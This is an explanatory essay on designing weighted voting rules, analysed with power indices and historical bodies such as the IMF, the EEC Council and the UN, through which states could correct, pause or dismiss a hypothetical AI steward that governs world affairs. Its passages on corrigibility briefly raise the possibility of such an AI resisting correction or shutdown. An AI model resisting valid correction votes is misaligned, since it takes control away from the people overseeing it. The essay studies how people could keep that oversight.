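# Weighted Voting Formulas for Correcting a Global AI Steward

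## What a correction vote decides and what a voting formula contains

In weighted voting, some members of a body cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote this way, as do the member governments of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A weighted voting formula sets how many votes each member has and how many votes are needed to pass a decision.

States might one day need a voting formula to control an artificial intelligence. Suppose that an AI more capable than any human institution runs world affairs, or coordinates some large part of them, and that humans keep the right to correct it, which a body of states exercises by voting. This AI is the steward. A correction vote is a vote to change the steward's instructions, pause it or end its mandate. The default is what happens if the vote fails. Usually the steward carries on as before.

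### Why the question arises

No steward exists today, but *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research group Forethought, gives one reason to think about the case. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can, has to choose a "constitution", a document of principles for it to follow. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say on what unclear passages mean and whether to change the text. If superintelligence follows quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military and stop anyone else from building a rival. It would then effectively be a world government, and its board would hold the power to correct the AI that governs.

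Forethought rightly hedges this conclusion heavily, since it depends on AI progress that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. Other countries could also break the monopoly, for instance by threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making until the leader shared its model. But states could also deliberately appoint a steward and give it a limited job.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an arrangement called "bounded superintelligent authority". The AI has authority over a specified domain, such as checking that states comply with a treaty, and national and local institutions keep authority over everything else. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and the arrangement needs periodic reauthorisation. Rost argues that a working off-switch is not enough, and that an identifiable human institution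 must also hold the political power to overrule the AI or end its role, and have the abilities needed to use that power.

An identifiable institution needs a list of members and a way of reaching decisions. The decisions could be made by a vote of states, a court or an elected world assembly, and Rost leaves the choice open. No published scheme seems to divide votes among states specifically for correcting a steward. Rost found no established literature even on the bounded role, and the nearest proposals concern votes within a joint project to build AGI. The evidence about formulas therefore has to come from lending banks, commodity agreements, the European Union and similar bodies. It is good evidence about the arithmetic, which is the same whatever the members are voting on, and fairly good evidence about how states bargain over votes. It is weaker evidence about the stakes, because a lender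 that makes a bad loan can lend more wisely the next year, while a correction that fails at the wrong moment might not get a second chance.

A voting formula also matters only if the steward obeys valid votes. Researchers call the property this requires corrigibility, meaning that the AI cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even where it has incentives to resist. Rost notes that it is an open question whether anyone can build a system that is both corrigible and capable enough to resist. Rost assumes an AI that at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and concedes that the governance framework is moot without this. The steward must also be able to recognise a valid vote, so the rules would have to settle beforehand who counts the votes, whether an abstention counts as a no, and who may call a vote.

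### The choices inside a formula

A drafter must decide five things: who is a member, what the votes are based on, the threshold for passing, whether there is a second condition, and what happens by default. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, divide the subject slightly differently, treating the threshold, the weighting system and the veto points as separate features, each of which can distribute influence unequally.

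Membership has to be settled first, because a state outside the body has no votes under any formula. If the steward had authority over the whole world, an excluded state would live under it with no say in its correction. It also matters whether countries join separately or as a bloc. ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, has seven members because the European Union sits as one. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, the EU holds about 45% of the votes and the other six members hold about 9% each. If each EU country had joined separately, ITER would have needed a quite different formula.

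Votes can be based on almost anything countable. Each state may have one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly. Votes may also follow population, money paid in (the World Bank), a formula for the size of a member's economy (the IMF), or use of a shared service, as at Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites. Sometimes governments negotiate the weights without a formula, as they did for the EU's Treaty of Nice. Mixtures are common. The IMF, for example, divides roughly 5% of its votes equally among members before allocating the rest. The drafter must also say whether the weights ever change. Fixed weights become outdated, but updating them from data gives members a reason to inflate the data.

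The pass mark is the share of votes needed to carry a decision. Voting theorists call it the "quota", but at the IMF a quota is a member's assigned share, which determines its financial contribution and most of its votes. One organisation can have several pass marks. The IMF requires 70% of the votes on some matters and 85% for amendments to its founding agreement, and the rules for a steward could likewise make a pause easier to obtain than a dismissal. Posner and Sykes describe a trade-off in which a higher pass mark makes agreement slower and harder to reach but leaves fewer states on the losing side of a decision. That protection is weaker than it looks in a correction vote, because a state that uses a high pass mark to block a correction it dislikes may later be unable to get one it wants.

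Some formulas add a second condition. In the Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on laws, many decisions need the support of 55% of the member states (currently 15), and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Petróczy and Csató (2023) study the effects of this rule. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) discusses "count and account" voting, which counts the same ballots twice, once equally and once weighted by each member's financial contribution. A second condition can also protect named groups of states. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, needs two-thirds of its members for substantive decisions and a majority in each of four chambers, including one for the largest consumers of the minerals and one for developing states. In the UN Security Council, the second condition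 is that none of the five permanent members objects.

### Why weight is not power

Leech and Leech, in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, argue that a country's power is its ability to decide the issue when the members vote, which depends on its own weight, everyone else's weight and the pass mark. The IMF and the World Bank officially call a country's number of votes its "voting power", but Leech and Leech object that this number is only the country's weight.

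*A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) gives an example in which three members, A, B and C, hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51 to pass. A and B together have 98 votes, A and C have 51, and B and C also have 51. So any two members can win, and none can win alone, as would happen if each held a third of the votes. If A wants to dismiss the steward and B wants to keep it, C decides with its 2 votes.

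Theorists call a coalition winning if its votes together reach the pass mark, and they call it a swing when one member's change of side turns a winning coalition into a losing one. A is a swing in the pair with B and in the pair with C. When all three vote yes, A is not a swing, because B and C would win without it. That gives A two swings, and the same count gives B two and C two. The three are equally powerful. (The power indices that theorists use are ways of turning such counts into shares.)

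If the pass mark rises by one vote, to 52, C has no power. A and C together now fall one vote short, so a proposal passes only if A and B agree, and they do not need C. This remains true up to a pass mark of 98. At 99 all three must agree, so C, whose weight is still 2, has a veto and is again as powerful as A or B.

Real bodies can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Most IMF members belong to a group of countries that shares one seat on the executive board. Leech and Leech worked out what would happen if each group settled its position by a weighted vote. In the Nordic and Baltic group, no country had a majority, yet Estonia's 920 votes could never have changed the result.

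### What happens when the vote fails

If a proposal fails, the default is that things stay as they are. This rule is easy to overlook because most organisations never have to state it. In a correction vote, it means that the steward keeps its instructions and mandate, and that any blocking minority, a set of members large enough to stop a decision, can keep the steward in place.

Drafters can reverse the burden of finding votes. At the World Trade Organization, rulings in trade disputes take effect automatically unless the members reach a consensus against them, so those who want to stop a ruling must find the votes. Rost's periodic reauthorisation would similarly end a steward's mandate on a set date unless the members renewed it. The Roman Republic also set a time limit on dictators appointed in an emergency, who had full authority for six months at most. In the best-known case, Cincinnatus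 gave it up after sixteen days in 458 BC.

Whether the steward stays or goes by default changes who can remove it, even if everyone's votes stay the same. Members A, B and C have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and the pass mark is 52. If the steward continues until the members dismiss it, the two large states, A and B, must both vote for dismissal. If its mandate lapses unless the members renew it, either A or B can end it alone by refusing, because the other large state and C have only 51 votes between them.

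Both defaults carry risks. A steward that continues by default may stay in place after most of the world has stopped consenting to it. If its mandate lapses by default, a large state can threaten to block each renewal, and the threat grows as the world comes to depend more on the steward. Rost requires that under any such scheme the wider system of government can still function if the AI has to be switched off. A lapse rule would depend heavily on that condition, and its drafter would have to say who takes over the steward's work when the mandate lapses. The two defaults can also be combined. For example, the mandate might continue until dismissal, while a pause would expire after a few months unless the members extended it.

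### From unanimity to weighted votes

States have argued about how to count their votes for about two centuries. Early international organisations decided by unanimity, on the view that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state against its will. During the drafting of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still held that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous" (Zamora 1980, *Voting in International Economic Organizations*). The League adopted unanimity for important questions, but in practice it increasingly used majority procedures.

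Majority voting entered international institutions through the technical unions that states set up in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to run shared services such as the post, where unanimity was not practical. Governments gave up their vetoes because the unions had narrow powers and because the delegates were often technical experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. A steward with authority over world affairs would have far broader powers, so this history gives little reason to expect that states would readily accept being outvoted on its correction. Yet requiring unanimity for a correction would serve them badly. Under the ordinary default, the steward keeps running unless the vote passes, so one state could block a correction that all the others wanted.

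Weighted voting seems to have begun in the Rhine's navigation commission, which Zamora dates to 1804. The commission used it to choose a chief inspector. The later International Institute of Agriculture let each state choose its class of contribution, which determined its number of votes. After the First World War, organisations that managed trade in a single commodity adopted weighted voting, which suited them because their job was narrow and exports and imports were easy to measure. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference founded the IMF and the World Bank, whose members could not choose their own level of contribution. The IMF used a formula to calculate each country's relative economic strength and assigned its quota on that basis, and the World Bank used the result. Most of the rest of the United Nations system settled on majority voting, with vetoes for the permanent members of the Security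 Council.

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought reports that roughly 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These percentages describe the rule each organisation's highest body had for ordinary business at its founding, and half of the organisations started with fewer than ten members, so the figures are a rough guide at best to what nearly two hundred states would accept for a steward. Development banks and commodity organisations favour weighted votes, whereas security organisations lean towards unanimity, and a steward with wide authority would do both kinds of work.

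The argument over weights continued after Bretton Woods. In 1976, after developing countries failed to get one vote per nation in a new UN fund for agriculture, they declared that they would "continue to fight" for it everywhere. O'Neill and Peleg see a recurring pattern in such disputes, in which rich states ask for more votes because they pay more and poor states appeal to sovereign equality. High-income countries still hold about 70% of the votes in the IMF, according to *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026).

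The IMF's executive board rarely holds a formal vote and instead looks for consensus. The weights still matter, because every director can work out who would win a vote.

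## Measuring how much power a vote carries

An IMF director can tell which side would win today by adding up the votes. Measuring a member's power under the rules takes longer because it means considering every way the members could divide. The usual method goes through all these divisions and counts each member's swings, the cases where changing that member's vote would change the result.

A coalition here is the set of members who vote yes, whether or not they agreed to vote together. Each member is either in a coalition or out of it, so a body of n members has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, or 64 for a body of six. This count includes the coalition with every member and the one with none.

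### Swings and the Banzhaf index

Counting swings one by one, as for members A, B and C, is slow in a larger body and invites mistakes, but there is a shortcut. Write ω for the number of winning coalitions and ωᵢ for the number that contain member i. Then ω − ωᵢ winning coalitions do without i. Add i to any one of these and the result is a winning coalition that does not need i. So exactly ω − ωᵢ of the winning coalitions containing i would survive its exit, and all the others are swings:

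swings of i = ωᵢ − (ω − ωᵢ) = 2ωᵢ − ω

In words, a member's swings equal twice the winning coalitions that contain it, minus all the winning coalitions.

The raw Banzhaf index (often called "absolute") divides a member's swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of coalitions the member could belong to. The result is the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome if every other member votes by tossing a fair coin. Some authors divide by 2ⁿ instead and get figures half as large, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. The normalised Banzhaf index divides a member's swings by the total swings of all members, so the shares add up to 1. Most published tables report this version.

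A member's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half its raw index, so a member with no power still gets its way half the time by luck.

### The Council of 1958, worked in full

The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, used weighted votes from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) use this system in *Voting in the European Union* to show how much a country's power can differ from its share of the votes.

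Seven coalitions reach 12 votes without Luxembourg. The three large states can win alone (12 votes), with Belgium (14), with the Netherlands (14) or with both (16). Any two large states can also win with both Belgium and the Netherlands (12), which gives three more. Adding Luxembourg to each of the seven gives another seven. Luxembourg's one vote cannot make any other coalition win, because the others have at most 10 votes without it. So 14 of the 64 coalitions win. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) reduces the rule further, to the four coalitions that have exactly 12 votes. Every other winning coalition is one of these four with extra members.

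Germany belongs to six of the seven basic coalitions, and so to 12 of the 14 winning coalitions, which gives it 2 × 12 − 14 = 10 swings. France and Italy also have 10 each. Belgium and the Netherlands each belong to 10 winning coalitions, so each has 6 swings. Luxembourg belongs to 7 and has 2 × 7 − 14 = 0 swings. The total is 42.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Winning coalitions containing it | Swings | Raw Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
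|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 12 | 10 | 5/16 | 5/21 (23.8%) | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 10 | 6 | 3/16 | 3/21 (14.3%) | 0.15 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the pass mark at 12, Luxembourg's vote could never decide the result, because the others would have had to cast exactly 11 votes in favour, and fours and twos always add up to an even number. The country still looked generously treated, since Germany had about two hundred times its population but only four times its votes. If Luxembourg had left the Council and the pass mark had stayed at 12, the other members' power would not have changed, as the calculations in *Brexit* (2018) confirm. Moving the pass mark by one vote in either direction would have made Luxembourg exactly as powerful as Belgium, with six swings each at 11 and four each at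 13.

The rule stood for about fifteen years. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), Steven Brams and Paul Affuso probably gave the first academic demonstration that Luxembourg had no power. That was in 1976, after an enlargement had already replaced the weights. A drafter can find such a defect in a few minutes with pencil and paper, before anyone signs.

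### The Shapley-Shubik index

The last column of the table gives each member's Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on a different thought experiment. Members declare their support one at a time, starting with the keenest, until their combined votes reach the pass mark. The member whose votes bring the total to the pass mark is the pivot. A member's index is the share of all possible orderings in which that member is the pivot. Every ordering has exactly one pivot, so the shares add up to 1 without any adjustment.

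Six members can line up in 720 orders, but Luxembourg is never the pivot and never changes which member is, so it can be left out, leaving 120 orderings of the other five. Belgium is the pivot only if the members ahead of it hold exactly 10 votes, which means the Netherlands and two of the three large states. There are three ways to choose those two states, and the three members ahead of Belgium can stand in 6 orders, with the third large state behind it. Belgium is therefore the pivot in 3 × 6 = 18 of the 120 orderings, a share of 0.15. The Netherlands has the same share, and the three large states split the remaining 84 orderings equally, 28 each, or 0.233.

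The general formula does this counting for any body. Take every coalition S that does not contain member i, loses as it stands and would win if i joined. Write s for the number of members in S. Then

Shapley-Shubik index of i = the sum, over all such S, of s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The factor s! counts the possible orders of the members ahead of i, and (n − s − 1)! counts the possible orders of those behind. These factors give more weight to a swing in a very small or very large coalition than to a swing in a mid-sized one, whereas the Banzhaf index weights all swings equally.

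### Power to act, to prevent and to initiate

A drafter also needs to know how easily the body as a whole can make decisions. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) proposed measuring this by the share of all coalitions that win, ω/2ⁿ, which he called the power of a collectivity to act. It is 14/64, or about 22%, for the 1958 Council. For today's EU Council it is 13.2%, according to Petróczy and Csató (2026) in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*.

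Coleman also split a single member's power in two. The power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left, calculated as the member's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, ω. The power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined, calculated as the same swings divided by the number of losing coalitions, 2ⁿ − ω. In 1958, Germany had a power to prevent of 10/14 (71%) and a power to initiate of 10/50 (20%). Belgium's figures were 43% and 12%.

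In a correction vote where the steward carries on by default, a state's power to prevent measures its ability to protect the steward, and its power to initiate measures its ability to get the steward corrected. The two can differ greatly. If the six members had needed unanimity, each would have had a power to prevent of 100% and a power to initiate of 1/63. The normalised Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices do not capture this difference. Both give each of six equal members one sixth under either unanimity or a simple majority, even though the body can hardly act at all under unanimity.

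Normalised figures also mislead in comparisons between rules. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) gives an example in which three members must all agree and a fourth member's vote never counts. The first member's raw index is 1/4 and its normalised share is 1/3. If the rule changes so that any three of the four can decide, the first member's raw index rises to 3/8 but its share falls to 1/4. A table of shares would therefore show a loss of power when the member has gained it. Felsenthal and Machover admit to having made this mistake in earlier work. Comparisons of formulas for a correction vote should therefore include the raw index and the power to act alongside the shares.

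### How the same idea kept being invented

The study of voting power has dealt with world government almost from the start. Lionel Penrose, an English psychiatrist and mathematician, published the measure now named after Banzhaf in 1946, in a paper about how to share out votes in an assembly of nations. The United Nations was new, and Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the paper was neglected partly because the Cold War ended the hope that the UN would grow into a world government. Hardly anyone in the field cited the paper before the late 1990s.

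The game theorist Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published their index in 1954, applying Shapley's general method for valuing a player's position in a game. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, rediscovered Penrose's measure while examining the county board of Nassau County, New York. American courts had begun to insist that every citizen's vote carry equal worth, and Banzhaf's article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", argued that weighted votes would not achieve this. The political scientist Douglas Rae reached an equivalent measure in 1969, and Coleman another, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work. Felsenthal and Machover credit an even earlier attempt to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as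 a bloc. He was right that weight and power can differ, but in the case that worried him they would have been almost exactly proportional.

Felsenthal and Machover think these reinventions did some harm because readers came to treat two different quantities as one. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence, the chance that a member's vote changes the outcome. Shapley and Shubik, on their reading, measured a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Coleman objected in 1971 that public bodies seldom have a prize to divide, since they pass or reject measures that affect everyone.

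A correction vote looks like Coleman's case. Dismissing the steward would affect the states that voted against it as much as those that voted for it, and the winners would have nothing to hand out. But if the same vote also decided who writes the steward's next instructions, the winners would gain a large prize.

### When the two indices disagree

For most weighted votes, the two indices give similar numbers. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a body with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a pass mark of 51, where the largest member gets 45% on the Shapley-Shubik index and 44% on the normalised Banzhaf index. The indices always rank the members in the same order if the rule uses a single set of weights.

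When a decision must meet two conditions, the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can rank members differently. Suppose a decision needs two votes from a chamber of four equal members and three votes from a second chamber, whose members hold 2, 1, 1 and 1. A member of the first chamber has 24 Banzhaf swings and a one-vote member of the second has 22, but the Shapley-Shubik index ranks the one-vote member higher. Kovács and colleagues found a rare real example while studying how the EU Council would work with more members. Anyone who ranks states under a double majority should therefore say which index they used.

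The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices differ most when one member is much bigger than the rest. Suppose one state holds 100 votes, 200 other states hold 1 each, and the pass mark is 151. In a random ordering, the number of small states ahead of the large one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. The large state is the pivot when that number is between 51 and 150, which is 100 cases out of 201, so its Shapley-Shubik index is just under one half. For the Banzhaf index, each small state is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. About 100 of them will vote yes, and the number will almost always be between 51 and 150, so the large state almost always decides the outcome. Its normalised Banzhaf index is nearly 100%, although it holds a third of the votes.

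The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices differ in whether they assume that members make up their minds separately. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Banzhaf index is a member's probability of deciding the vote if each member has its own independent chance of saying yes. The Shapley-Shubik index is the same probability if all members share one chance of saying yes, which is unknown beforehand. Some proposals then appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost no one. Petróczy and Csató prefer the Shapley-Shubik index for the EU because support from some governments makes support from others more likely. Felsenthal and Machover object that a shared chance treats members like clones, which is itself an assumption about their opinions.

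As a rough guide, Napel recommends the Banzhaf index when an outsider puts a fixed proposal to a yes-or-no vote, and the Shapley-Shubik index when the voting body shapes the proposal itself and opinions fall along a scale, such as from strict to lenient. By that guide, the Banzhaf index suits a vote to pause the steward, and the Shapley-Shubik index suits a vote on new instructions, which states would negotiate clause by clause.

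All these calculations also assume that members vote yes or no. They still hold if an abstention counts as a no. But if an abstention removes a vote from the count, or if a large state can abstain without triggering its veto, as in the UN Security Council, the indices must be adapted to treat abstaining as a third option. Felsenthal and Machover found that almost all authors had misstated the Security Council's rule by treating it as a yes-or-no vote.

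### Computing power for nearly two hundred states

The 193 members of the United Nations could form more coalitions than any computer can list (the number has 59 digits). Listing them is unnecessary because only a coalition's vote total matters, and school algebra can count how many coalitions have each total.

Write one factor for each member, 1 + xʷ, where w is the member's weight. The 1 stands for staying out and the xʷ for joining. Multiply the factors together, and the number in front of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that many votes. For the 1958 Council without Luxembourg, the product is

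(1 + x⁴)³ (1 + x²)² = 1 + 2x² + 4x⁴ + 6x⁶ + 6x⁸ + 6x¹⁰ + 4x¹² + 2x¹⁴ + x¹⁶

The terms from x¹² upward give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 winning coalitions, as before. Mathematicians call such a product a generating function. The product without a member's factor gives its number of swings, which is the sum of the coefficients for powers of x from the pass mark minus the member's weight to one below the pass mark. Belgium has six swings, because six coalitions of the other five members hold 10 or 11 votes. The Shapley-Shubik index needs a second variable, y, in each factor (1 + yxʷ), so that the power of y shows how many members have joined.

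The computation grows with the number of votes rather than the number of coalitions. For 193 states sharing 100,000 votes, the multiplication takes about 20 million additions, which an ordinary laptop does in moments. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) gives a faster method, whose running time for the Banzhaf index hardly grows with the number of members. Weights with very many digits still slow the calculation, so a formula that gave states one vote per inhabitant would be easier to analyse after rounding populations to the nearest hundred thousand. The coalition counts run to dozens of digits, and a program that rounds them can badly misstate the power of the smallest states.

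The version with two letters also handles a double majority of states and people, since it already counts coalitions by both members and votes. A more complicated rule may require sampling, in which the program draws a million random coalitions or orderings and records how often each state decides the outcome. If a state's true index is 1%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.02 percentage points of it. If the true index is one in a million, the sample may contain no swings for that state, so an estimate of zero would not show that the state has no power.

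Even with so many members, a drafter may need to calculate each member's voting power. Penrose argued that as a body grows, the ratio between two members' powers approaches the ratio between their weights, and others later proved this for many cases. The results require that no single member keep a large share of the votes, and for the Banzhaf index they cover only a simple majority. A formula based on population or economic size could easily give one member a large share, and the Banzhaf results would not apply to a supermajority rule.

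### Finding weights that give a wanted distribution of power

A drafter usually starts with a view about how much power each state should have. Finding the weights and pass mark that produce that distribution is called the inverse problem, and it usually has no exact solution. With three members, Shapley-Shubik power can be divided in only four ways: one member has all of it, two have half each, all three have a third each, or one has two thirds and the others a sixth each. If negotiators agreed to divide power 50%, 30% and 20%, no choice of weights and pass mark would produce that split.

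A body with more members has more possible patterns of power, but still a finite number. *On the inverse power index problem* (Kurz, 2012) gives algorithms that find the closest achievable rule and cites a result of Noga Alon and Paul Edelman that some distributions of Banzhaf power have no close approximation. Exhaustive search works up to nine members. Napel reports that beyond about a dozen, trial and error may do better than exact methods. A trial-and-error program starts with weights proportional to the desired power, computes the indices, raises the weights of states that fall short, lowers the others and repeats. In a body of nearly 200 members, none of them far larger than the rest, the remaining error tends to be very small.

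One method matches each state's normalised Banzhaf index exactly to its intended share of power. It sets the state's weight equal to that share and, before each vote, draws the pass mark at random from between half and all of the votes. Napel notes that such rules seem to play no role in practice. A correction vote would be a bad place to introduce them, because states trying to stop a steward would not know how much support they needed.

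Solved weights also go out of date when a member joins or one state's weight changes, because either change alters everyone's power. A treaty that promises a distribution of power would therefore have to specify how to recalculate the weights, including which power index and rounding method to use, as well as the initial weights.

### Do the indices mean anything?

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis think that studies of the EU based on these indices mean rather little, and in 2001 they called for "a moratorium on the proliferation of index-based studies". They object that the indices leave out governments' preferences as well as procedure, such as who drafts a proposal and who may amend it. Governments with similar preferences vote together, so many of the coalitions that the indices count would never form. In their view, a state with views near the middle may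 have far more say than its index shows, and a state with extreme views may have far less.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, answer that the indices leave out members' preferences deliberately. The indices describe the power that the rules give each member before anyone knows what the members will want, and Felsenthal and Machover argue that a constitution should be judged this way because it outlasts its members' preferences. Britain and Spain, for example, might disagree sharply on fishing and nearly agree on the next item. On this account, current politics can raise or lower a state's actual power, but nobody can measure that effect without first measuring the state's power under the rules. Coleman had similarly said that power under the rules helps predict behaviour but is not enough to predict it by itself. Defenders of the indices also point out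 that the method can account for procedure by combining several bodies into one larger voting game. Napel and Mika Widgrén compared the standard indices with a model of strategic bargaining in the EU and found the indices a fairly good first approximation.

Another criticism concerns the assumption that votes behave like coin tosses. If citizens voted independently and at random, an electorate four times the size would have half the percentage margin, just as a long run of coin tosses comes out nearer to half heads than a short one. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this against state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. In the best-fitting curve, four times the voters shrank the margin by only about a fifth. Results were similar for elections to American legislatures and national elections in Europe.

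This happens because opinion swings together across a region or a whole country. Gelman and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing the national swing from the presidential data and grouping congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The results then fit the coin-tossing pattern almost perfectly. Gelman and colleagues apply this finding to the square-root rule, a proposal for allocating votes by population that relies on the same coin-tossing assumption.

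Those data come from citizens voting within countries, so the article does not show how badly the indices fail when governments vote in a council. But the reason for the failure still applies, since governments also react to the same events. It also exposes a weak point in the defence. Not knowing which side each state will take justifies treating the states alike, but it does not justify assuming that they decide independently, which is a factual claim and often false. If the 193 members of the General Assembly tossed coins, fewer than two votes in a million would produce a two-thirds majority of the whole membership, yet the Assembly reaches such majorities every year.

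For a rare vote on an unforeseen crisis, the defenders of power indices make a stronger case than Garrett and Tsebelis. No record exists of how states vote on correcting a steward, and today's alliances are a poor guide to who would want it stopped, since that would depend on whom the steward had harmed and whom it had enriched. A drafter who built present preferences into the weights would be guessing. However, Gelman and colleagues make the stronger case against assuming that states would vote independently. A failure serious enough to prompt a vote would probably affect many states at once, or divide them into those that benefit from the steward's services and those that pay for them. Either way, they would vote in large groups.

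Some findings need no probabilities and so hold in any crisis, such as Luxembourg's lack of any swing, the existence of a veto, or the smallest group of states that can win. If every coalition that wins under one formula also wins under another, then the second makes correction at least as easy, whatever the states want. The two indices are weaker evidence. When a state scores very differently on them, its scores depend largely on an assumption about how opinions move together. In that case, it is worth redoing the count with likely blocs voting as one, such as the twenty states most dependent on the steward.

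A power index is an average over many imagined votes. In an ordinary council, that average is close to what members experience, since a government that loses on farm prices in March may win on fishing in June. But a correction vote might happen only once, and a state with a respectable index could lose it with no later vote to make up for the loss. The drafter therefore has more reason than usual to look beyond the average and ask which groups of states could block a correction and which could never pass one.

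## One vote for every state

The simplest formula gives every state one vote. Because the votes are equal, each state's share of power matches its share of the votes, and no member can hold a vote that never changes the outcome, as Luxembourg did in the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958.

### How the General Assembly votes

The United Nations General Assembly is the best-known body that votes this way. Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each of its 193 members one vote. "Important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The important questions include recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. A state that abstains counts as not voting, so if 60 members abstain on an important question, 89 of the remaining 133 can carry it.

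The rule of one vote per state is based on sovereign equality, the doctrine that no state has legal authority over another, whatever their size. Majority voting keeps that equality but removes the veto each state had under unanimity.

Article 18's list of important questions, which need a two-thirds majority, does not include dismissing a steward. If a drafter copied the article for a correction vote, a simple majority could dismiss the steward, and another simple majority could decide that future dismissals needed two-thirds. It would be safer to write the required majority into the treaty. Article 19 suspends the vote of a member that owes two full years' contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A similar clause in a steward's treaty could take the vote away from some of the poorest states that live under the steward.

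### The bargain of 1945

The great powers accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly, which could rarely compel them to do anything. The Assembly mostly makes recommendations. It must refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. The Council can bind every member, and its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have a veto. According to Forethought, the permanent members demanded the veto, and the other states insisted on a supermajority in return.

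Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who took part in the debates that led to the UN, thought the great powers wanted an Assembly that would mainly advise the Council. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) agree in *The General Assembly*, and add that the equal vote may have been a deliberate attempt to weaken the Assembly. That motive is hard to prove, but the Assembly is certainly weak. By 2018 it had passed more than 18,000 resolutions, most of them with no practical effect. Its resolution on the safe use of AI is also only a recommendation, though Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) calls its passage historic.

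The main exception is the UN's budget, which the Assembly approves and divides among the members. In 2019–2021, the 129 members with the lowest assessments, enough for a two-thirds majority, together paid about 1.6% of it. So large states have agreed that small ones may outvote them on a binding matter, but the sums are small. *Revitalizing the United Nations* (Schwartzberg, 2004) put the American share of the regular budget at less than a dollar per person a year.

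The bargain suited the United States at first. For about a decade it and its allies had a working majority in the Assembly, and the Soviet Union cast some 80 vetoes in the Council, most of them to keep out new members. As colonies became independent, membership grew from 51 to 126 by 1969, and the American majority disappeared although the voting rule had not changed.

This history is weak evidence of whether large states would accept equal votes over a steward. An Assembly resolution has no effect unless governments carry it out, and powerful governments often ignore it. A steward that obeyed valid votes would carry them out itself, so equal votes on correcting it would give small states a kind of power that the great powers withheld from them in 1945.

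### How few people can make a majority

The table shows how many people the smallest possible majorities represent, assuming all 193 members vote. The 2026 populations come from Worldometer's *Population by Country*, which uses the UN's projections.

| Least populous members | What they can do together | Population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | Carry a decision that needs two-thirds | 727 million | 8.8% |
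| 97 | Carry a decision that needs a simple majority | 285 million | 3.4% |
| 65 | Block a decision that needs two-thirds | 78 million | 0.9% |

India and China, with 35% of the world's people, have two votes out of 193.

Forethought argues against equal votes on the ground that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. Only 63 UN members are small enough for that, with less than a hundredth of the American population. Counting every entry that small in Worldometer's list, including territories such as Guam and Puerto Rico, gives 101, which may be where Forethought's figure came from. The 100 smallest UN members would each have at least 35 times the American voting power per person. A citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 9,400 people, would have some 37,000 times the voting power of an American.

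Schwartzberg, an American geographer who spent decades on plans to reform the UN, concedes that the smallest states seldom vote together, since Liechtenstein and Kiribati have little in common. But he argues that small states are so numerous that an unrepresentative majority does not need all of them. A steward might also give small states a common interest they lack today. Countries that cannot defend themselves would benefit most if it kept the peace, and 65 of them could keep it in office against the wishes of almost everyone else.

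### Are a steward's subjects states or people?

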